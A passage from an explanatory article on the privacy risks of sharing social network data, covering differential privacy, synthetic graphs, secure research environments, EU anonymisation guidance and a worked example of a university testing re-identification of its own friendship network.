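More outside data can't break this limit, since the attacker in the example already knew everything except the one secret tie. An AI agent can't get around it with cleverer analysis either, because anything computed from a differentially private output has the same guarantee.

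The node version of differential privacy needs far more noise than the edge version. In a graph of 10,000 people, one person could in theory have ties to all the others, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that person's presence. If people have 20 ties each on average, the graph has 100,000 ties. At ε = 1, the edge version would typically change the published count of ties by about 1, and the node version by about 10,000.

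### What the guarantee leaves open

The edge version protects single ties, so it can hide whether Nadia knows Tom, but its guarantee is too weak to ensure that it hides an extremely well-connected person's many ties. The guarantee for *k* ties together is only as strong as the guarantee for one tie with a budget of *k*ε. At ε = 0.5, an attacker's odds about whether Nadia has all four of her ties or none could change by a factor of about 7. For a Reed College student with 39 contacts, the factor is about 300 million, so the guarantee is useless.

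Neither version hides facts about groups. A differentially private output could show that members of a religious minority mostly know one another, which would still allow the earlier guess about Nadia's religion. The guarantee permits this because the output would have been almost the same without Nadia in the data.

An attacker can also infer some ties from others. D'Silva and colleagues describe an example in which the first friendship between two separate communities leads to many more. Noise that hides any one of these ties may not hide that the communities have joined, so an attacker can infer that somebody made the first connection. The attacker in the counting example couldn't benefit from this, because they already knew all the other ties. D'Silva and colleagues say that nobody has solved this problem for graphs. Some extensions of differential privacy allow for such dependence, but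 they require more noise, and researchers have rarely applied them to networks.

### How useful are private graphs?

Publishing a whole graph is much harder than publishing one count. A common approach is to measure some features of the real graph, add noise, and generate an artificial graph that fits the noisy measurements. D'Silva and colleagues tested eight methods that satisfy edge differential privacy on four social networks of 4,039 to 58,228 people, with privacy budgets from 0.5 to 20.

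Most methods reproduced simple features, such as the share of possible ties that exist, reasonably well. In most cases they also preserved rankings by PageRank, a measure of importance that Google developed for web pages. But for most methods, the communities in the artificial graph had almost nothing in common with the real ones, even with the largest budgets, so such a graph would be of little use to someone studying segregation, for example.

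The node-level methods did worse. Two recent ones deleted nearly all the people or ties and replaced them with random ones. D'Silva and colleagues calculated that one of these methods would have to delete each person with a probability of almost exactly 1, even with only 200 people and a privacy budget of 100, which gives extremely weak protection. A third method added far too many ties. The fourth, PrivDPR, preserved most features well, but the researchers concluded that node-level methods aren't yet useful enough for practice.

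D'Silva and colleagues also attacked the edge-level graphs made from the smallest network. A program that guessed whether two people had a tie was right about 60% of the time, and its accuracy hardly changed as the budget rose from 1 to 9. The researchers call this a substantial loss of privacy and suggest that the attack uses large-scale patterns, which noise designed to hide a single tie barely affects.

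The 60% result doesn't show that the guarantee failed, because a budget of 1 would allow up to 73% if half of the tested pairs had a tie, as is usual in such tests. Only about 1% of all pairs in this network have a tie, so most of the ties reported by a program this weak would be false. It is more worrying that a smaller budget gave no extra protection against this attack.

### When the program breaks the promise

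A privacy proof protects people only if the code correctly implements the method it covers. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) checked this for PrivDPR by auditing the code its inventors had released.

The auditor takes two graphs that differ by one person and runs the program many times on each, looking for a feature that appears much more often in one set of outputs than in the other. Suppose some feature appears in 60% of the outputs from the first graph and 5% from the second. Ignoring δ, the true ε must be at least

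ln(0.60 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.5,

so a claim that ε is 1 would be false. The auditor then repeats the test with fresh outputs, to make sure that the difference wasn't a coincidence.

PrivDPR's code failed for every pair of graphs in the audit, including pairs based on real networks. It had looked very safe in the earlier study, where an attack on its graphs recovered almost nothing. An attack tests only one way of exploiting the output, so it can miss a broken guarantee. An audit can miss one too, since some of the features D'Silva and colleagues tried didn't reveal the problem. So a clean audit is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the program is safe.

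Speed is another obstacle. D'Silva and colleagues ruled out one edge-level method because its running time grows with the seventh power of the number of people, or about 10²⁵ steps for their smallest network. Theorists are still improving such methods, as in the recent paper *Polynomial-Time Differentially Private Synthetic Graph Release with Nearly-Linear Additive Error* (2026). But running in polynomial time doesn't by itself make an algorithm practical, since the seventh-power method does too.

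### Synthetic graphs without a guarantee

A data holder can also train a generative model on real graphs and release only the *synthetic graphs* it produces. Their nodes need not correspond to real people, but the model may have memorised some of its training data.

In *Measuring Legislature-Aligned Privacy Risks in Synthetic Graphs*, Mălan, Al Kurdi and colleagues tested five such models on social and financial data. In one attack, they looked for a description that fitted exactly one real person, such as a plumber over 60 with at most ten contacts. In another, they guessed a hidden attribute from known ones. They also tried to match partial records that belonged to the same person.

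An attacker could guess some of this from general patterns, without any leak. Mălan and colleagues therefore compared the attack's success rate on people in the training data with its success rate on similar people who weren't:

risk = (training rate − control rate) ÷ (1 − control rate).

If an attacker is right about 60% of the people in the training data and 20% of the others, the risk is 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. For some models trained on ego networks, the risk from singling people out or guessing their attributes was close to 1. The risk from linking partial records was much lower. Large graphs with few attributes were generally harder to attack, though not completely safe.

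More realistic synthetic graphs were often riskier, though not always. Releasing more graphs from the same model also helps the attacker, because a description that singles out one node in several of them is more likely to fit a real person than one that does so in only one.

Synthetic graphs also limit what researchers can learn. Romanini and colleagues point out that these graphs are useful only for questions that can be answered with the model behind them. One common model reproduces communities but not the finer structure around each person, and another has the opposite weakness. A researcher who finds an unexpected pattern in a synthetic graph can't tell from that graph alone whether the pattern exists in the real one.

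### Keeping the data inside

Statistical offices usually keep the real graph of their population networks and let approved researchers work on it. *CBS' Person Network (PN) file* (Das, van der Laan and colleagues, 2023) describes how Statistics Netherlands (CBS) made its population network available this way. Researchers connect to a protected server from their own computers. The statistical offices in Denmark, Sweden and Slovenia use similar systems, according to sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a guide to protecting official statistics.

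Controlled environments give researchers the real ties, with no noise or deletions. However, *It does what it says on the tin* (2026), a paper on synthetic data, explains that researchers there work under strict supervision and without internet access, and that getting permission can be long and difficult. It suggests giving them synthetic files so that they can plan their work and write code while they wait. A graph for testing code needs the right format but not realistic ties, so the data holder can avoid most of the risk that Mălan and colleagues found.

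The internet ban is an important protection against an AI agent because, inside the environment, the agent couldn't look up friend lists or check a candidate's employer. It could still recognise some people from its training data, just as a human researcher might recognise a neighbour.

The other main safeguard is limiting what researchers can take out of the data environment. CBS's *Guidelines for microdata environment output* (2026) forbid taking out data about individuals, which would rule out the graph. Every figure in a table must represent at least ten people. No cell may contain more than 90% of the people in its row or column, because the table would then reveal something about nearly everyone in that group. The earlier example of the 300 people who all called the same clinic would break this rule. Two checkers review each output.

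But the checkers look at each output separately, and the researcher is responsible for making sure that a new output is safe in combination with earlier ones. Suppose one table shows that 40 of a company's 250 employees have a certain illness, and another, which leaves out a single employee, shows 39 of 249. Each table is harmless alone, but together they reveal that the omitted employee has the illness.

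A *query system* keeps researchers even further from the records by returning only answers to their questions. Even if it adds noise to every answer, it needs a limit on the total number of questions. At ε = 0.1, a noisy count is typically off by about 10. An attacker who asks the same question 100 times and gets fresh noise each time can average the answers and reduce the error to about 1. Together, the 100 answers use a total budget of ε = 10, which gives almost no protection. The system therefore has to add up the budgets of all its answers and stop once they reach a set total, even if honest researchers still have questions.

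### When the analyst is an AI agent

AI agents can already do a researcher's work in such an environment. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents received a hypothesis and a dataset, chose how to clean the data and which statistical method to use, and wrote the code and a report. Each run was limited to an hour.

CBS also aims for a checker to be able to review an output within an hour. A hundred agents working in parallel could therefore produce enough output in one hour to keep a checker busy for a hundred hours. Bär, Kuin and Verkooijen (2026), in *Output checking*, report that checking at CBS was already under growing pressure because it was largely manual while the datasets were becoming more numerous and complex, and they describe a new application that supports the process. Agents would also increase the risk from combined outputs, since a researcher can hardly compare hundreds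 of new tables with everything already published.

Access rules written for people also complicate the use of agents. CBS requires anyone who can see a researcher's screen to have signed a confidentiality statement, and it doesn't let researchers share their login tokens. An agent that runs on an outside company's servers would need to send data there, which would defeat the purpose of the environment. Running the model inside the environment, without an internet connection, would be safer.

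*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for sensitive data. An outside agent would agree on a precise task with the institution that holds the data, and the institution's own certified agent, or a human expert, would carry it out on a secure internal network. The outside agent would never see the graph, but it would still receive the answers. It could request a series of reasonable-looking analyses and subtract one result from another, so the institution would need to track what all the answers reveal together.

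## How should a data holder judge a network before sharing it?

Before choosing between an open release, an altered graph and a secure environment, a data holder needs to know how much risk the law allows. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to *personal data*, which is information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. A university that wrongly calls a friendship network anonymous and puts it online has therefore published its students' personal data.

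### The EU test

A person is identifiable if somebody could tell them apart from others by means "reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on applying this test in July 2026, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, the chance can be insignificant because identification is impossible, would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour, or is prohibited by law. The uniqueness of the records is therefore only one factor the data holder should consider, along with who can get the file, what outside data exist, what they cost to obtain, and which technology is available or foreseeable.

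The EDPB warns against arguing that nobody would have a motive to re-identify people, partly because it can happen by accident, as it might to an honest researcher using an AI agent. A contract that forbids re-identification does not make it prohibited by law, and should only supplement technical protections.

The test also covers everyone in the file. If the risk is significant for even a few people, the data holder has to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handles those people's records separately. An attack can succeed by identifying one person, as long as the attacker has good reason to trust the identification. In an example from the EDPB, someone estimates the salary of every employee in an organisation, but the attack fails because only one estimate is right and the attacker can't tell which. An average uniqueness score is therefore not enough to judge the risk, and an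 attacker's precision matters as much as their recall.

The answer can also depend on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice considered data that the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had passed to another organisation. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the Court endorsed a "relative" approach, under which the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. But the agency still had to tell people who would receive their data, whether or not the recipients could identify anyone, because the data were personal for the agency when it collected them.

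A university that keeps its students' names must treat its own copy as personal data, even if a recipient's copy is anonymous. An open release must be anonymous to anyone who might download it, including the students' friends. In an earlier case about a press release, the possible readers included investigative journalists with better research skills than the average person.

### Singling out, linking and inference

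In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor set three criteria for anonymous data. The 2026 draft keeps them in a revised form.

| 2014 criterion | 2026 name | A network fails if | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singling out | No Record Isolation | somebody's record is unique in the file | uniqueness score |
| Linkability | No Linkage | an attacker can connect a record to data about the same person elsewhere | matching attack |
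| Inference | No Inference | an attacker can use the file to learn something meaningful about a particular person | checks for shared attributes and predictable ties |

A file that meets all three is anonymous. One that fails needs further analysis, and may still turn out to be anonymous.

A uniqueness score measures only the risk of singling out, because linking depends on data outside the file. Creţu and colleagues argue that the phone records they studied fail the linkability criterion, because their attack connected the same people's records from different periods.

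The EDPB suggests testing for inference by comparing what an attacker can learn from the file with what they could learn from a version made without the target's record. The earlier guess about Nadia's religion would be acceptable if the attacker could make it equally well from a file without her record. But the file would fail if the attacker could use it to narrow her down to a few people who had all had the same illness.

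A high score doesn't settle the legal question either. In 2026 the European Commission was deciding how Google's parent company must share search data with rival search engines. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the European Data Protection Board called the click data highly unique but accepted a form of anonymisation backed by contracts. A university would be unwise to treat this as a precedent, because the board's chair, Talus (2026), called the comments "highly contextual" in the letter and warned that the measures might not be enough in other cases.

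American health privacy law offers a simpler route, called the "safe harbour". *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) says that a health organisation using it must remove 18 kinds of information, such as names, email addresses and all dates more precise than a year, and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. This suits tables better than networks, because such a list doesn't obviously cover the pattern of ties. An organisation that has successfully attacked its own graph might also have such knowledge, which would rule out the safe harbour. Alternatively, a statistical expert can document that the risk is "very small", which is much closer to the EU test.

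### The rules in December 2026

The EDPB's guidelines are still a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the public consultation. Once final, they will replace the 2014 opinion. Data holders who judged a file anonymous under that opinion before the new guidelines don't have to repeat the assessment, although the EDPB considers it good practice to check again from time to time.

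The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital rules. According to Lexgo, a legal news site, the proposal would have written a relative standard into the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the supervisor for the EU's own institutions opposed this in February 2026, and national governments opposed it too. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October, and that position keeps the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The position also includes new wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

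Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting it, also wants to keep the current definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). For now, data holders should use that definition and the Court's reading of it.

### When effort stops being disproportionate

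Cheaper investigation matters because the legal test depends on how much effort it takes to identify someone. A person who would gain $50 from identifying a student wouldn't pay an investigator $288 for four hours' work at $72 an hour, but might well spend $5 on an AI agent.

The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the cost of running re-identification methods and of gathering information from several public sources. It says this could significantly increase the means reasonably likely to be used to identify people. The effect is smaller where the necessary information isn't public.

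### An invented university

Suppose a university wants to share a friendship network of 5,000 students who have 40 friends each on average, or 100,000 ties. The ties come from the university's own app, where only students can see them. The file also lists each student's year of study and whether they have been treated for depression, which 10% have. The results below are invented to illustrate the method, and a real network could give very different ones.

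The university first lists the outside data that exist for these people. Students know their own circles of friends well, and strangers can see follower lists on other sites, team pages and tagged photos. The list also includes earlier releases of the same network. To find out how much a stranger could collect, the university asks 100 volunteers for permission to look for their friendships online. It finds 30% of their ties in the app, plus one false tie for every ten real ones. These figures are more useful than an assumed error rate because they describe the people and the kind of tie in this file.

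Next, the university computes uniqueness.

| What the attacker knows | Unique students |
|---|---|
| Ego network | 90% |
| Ego network and year of study | 94% |
| Ego network, year of study and health label | 95% |
| Everything within two steps, ties only | 99% |
| Ego network, with counts up to 5% wrong | 25% |

The third row counts every column in the file, as the EDPB's first criterion requires. The second row is more realistic for an attacker who doesn't know the health label and wants to discover it.

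The last row allows for errors in what the attacker knows. A 5% error rate might be realistic for a close friend of the target, but not for a stranger who finds only 30% of the ties. To measure the risk from that stranger, the university has to try to re-identify people in its own graph.

### Attacking the graph

The university needs a second copy of the network, with names attached. It could make one by deleting ties at random from the graph it plans to release, but an older copy is better because it differs in real ways, such as a student having since moved to a new group of friends. Creţu and colleagues similarly split their phone records by date.

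The university takes the app's network from a year earlier and hides ties until the copy is as incomplete as the volunteers' online traces. It hides more ties for students who post little, since an attacker would find less about them. It also adds false ties at the measured rate. The copy includes some people who have since left, so that not everyone in it has a match. Without seeing the correct answers, the testers then run a program that spreads outward from 30 seeds.

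They should report precision and recall at more than one confidence threshold. The table leaves out the seeds.

| Threshold | Students named | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,500 | 1,200 | 80% | 24% |
| Strict | 400 | 392 | 98% | 8% |

Under the EU test, the strict result is the more serious of the two because the attacker can trust nearly every name. It looks less serious if the university considers only recall.

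This attack doesn't include finding the outside data, so the university also has an AI agent try the whole task on consenting people. Lermen and colleagues describe two ways to run such tests without exposing people who want to stay anonymous. The first, used in their Hacker News test, relies on people who have publicly linked their accounts. The second splits one person's activity into two profiles, for example by date, and checks whether the agent can match them. Both methods can make an attack look more successful than it would be in practice, the second because the two halves may be more alike than a person's real accounts on different sites.

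Networks add another difficulty, because a volunteer's ties also reveal information about friends who haven't agreed to take part. The university could limit the test to ties between volunteers, but this would remove most of the pattern of ties the agent needs for matching. It could use synthetic students instead, but the agent would find nothing about them online unless somebody also invented web pages for them. A reasonable compromise is to let one agent search the web only for the volunteers' public ties. A second agent, inside a secure environment with no internet access, then matches these ties to the graph. The testers check the answers for the volunteers and delete everything else.

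Suppose the agents name 20 of the 100 volunteers and get 17 right, for a precision of 85% and a recall of 17%. With only 20 names, the true precision could be anywhere from about 60% to 97%. Still, the test shows that an attacker could carry out the whole attack without the university's older copy.

### What would a correct match reveal?

In the strict attack, about 39 of the 392 correctly identified students would have had treatment for depression. The attacker would learn that the other 353 or so had no treatment on record, which is also health information. Of the eight students matched to the wrong node, about one would wrongly appear to have had treatment. The matches would also expose friendships between identified students that they had kept off public sites.

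The university should also look for people whose health label an attacker could learn without finding their node.

Removing the health label would make a match much less harmful, but an attacker could still identify students and see their friendships.

### Three possible decisions

This file is too risky to release openly. The attack identified almost 400 students with high confidence, using information that a stranger could plausibly collect. A student who knows their friends' social circles could do even better at identifying those friends.

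The university then tries deleting three quarters of the ties at random, which reduces the average number of friends to ten and uniqueness from 90% to 8%. On average, about three of each student's ties still appear in both the altered graph and the attacker's copy. When the testers repeat the strict attack, they name 60 students, 54 of them correctly. The university therefore decides not to publish this version either, though someone who judged it by its uniqueness score might have.

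A research institute in another country also asks to study the original network. Its researchers would work on the university's server, without internet access or a list of students, and the university would check every output. The uniqueness score is still 90%, but testers who try to identify students under the same conditions identify nobody, because they have nothing to match the graph with. The university approves the request. A committee that looked only at the scores could have made the wrong decision both times, refusing the institute and publishing the altered graph.

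The data might even be anonymous for the institute under the Court's relative approach, but the university would be wise not to depend on that. In a similar example, the EDPB considers hackers, public authorities and people who receive a file by mistake, as well as the approved researchers. The research institute in that example concludes that a leak is very unlikely to reach anyone who knows the people in the data. AI agents weaken this sort of reasoning for a friendship network, because a stranger who obtained the file could then use one to collect outside data. Keeping the only copy on the university's server is therefore an important part of the decision.

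### When an attack finds nobody

A failed attack shows only that one attacker failed, using particular outside data and methods on a limited budget. Even if the agents had identified none of the 100 volunteers, they might still be able to identify 3% of students, which is 150 people at this university. With that success rate, they would have about a 5% chance of failing on all 100 volunteers. Volunteers may also differ from other students, for example by having fewer secrets or a smaller presence online.

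Testers can also miss something, as the team in the British survey test did until it used one more column. A successful attack is therefore a strong reason not to release a file, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that releasing it is safe. The university should record the conditions of each test so that a later team can see what earlier teams did not try.

A secure environment lets the university correct its mistakes. The university can repeat the attack each year, or sooner if somebody leaks a large friend list or publishes a better matching method, and it can withdraw access if the risk has grown. It can't undo an open release. Researchers still use the withdrawn college Facebook networks, for example. If better tools make people in a published file identifiable, the file becomes personal data again under the EDPB's guidelines, but the university can't delete the copies on other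 people's computers.

The risk therefore has to stay low for as long as the information could hurt someone. If there were a 5% chance each year that a new tool or leak would expose the students, the chance of exposure within 20 years would be about 64%. A record of treatment for depression could still matter to a former student after that long.

Lermen and colleagues note that earlier research found withholding detailed structured data was generally the only effective defence. That is too strict for a few noisy counts, but it seems right for a friendship network with a health label. For less sensitive networks, the EDPB recommends a safety margin in case attackers' abilities improve. Before an open release, the university could repeat its attack with 60% of the ties instead of 30% and several times as many seeds. If that attack confidently identified students, the university should keep the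 network on its server, even if no attacker could collect that much information today.
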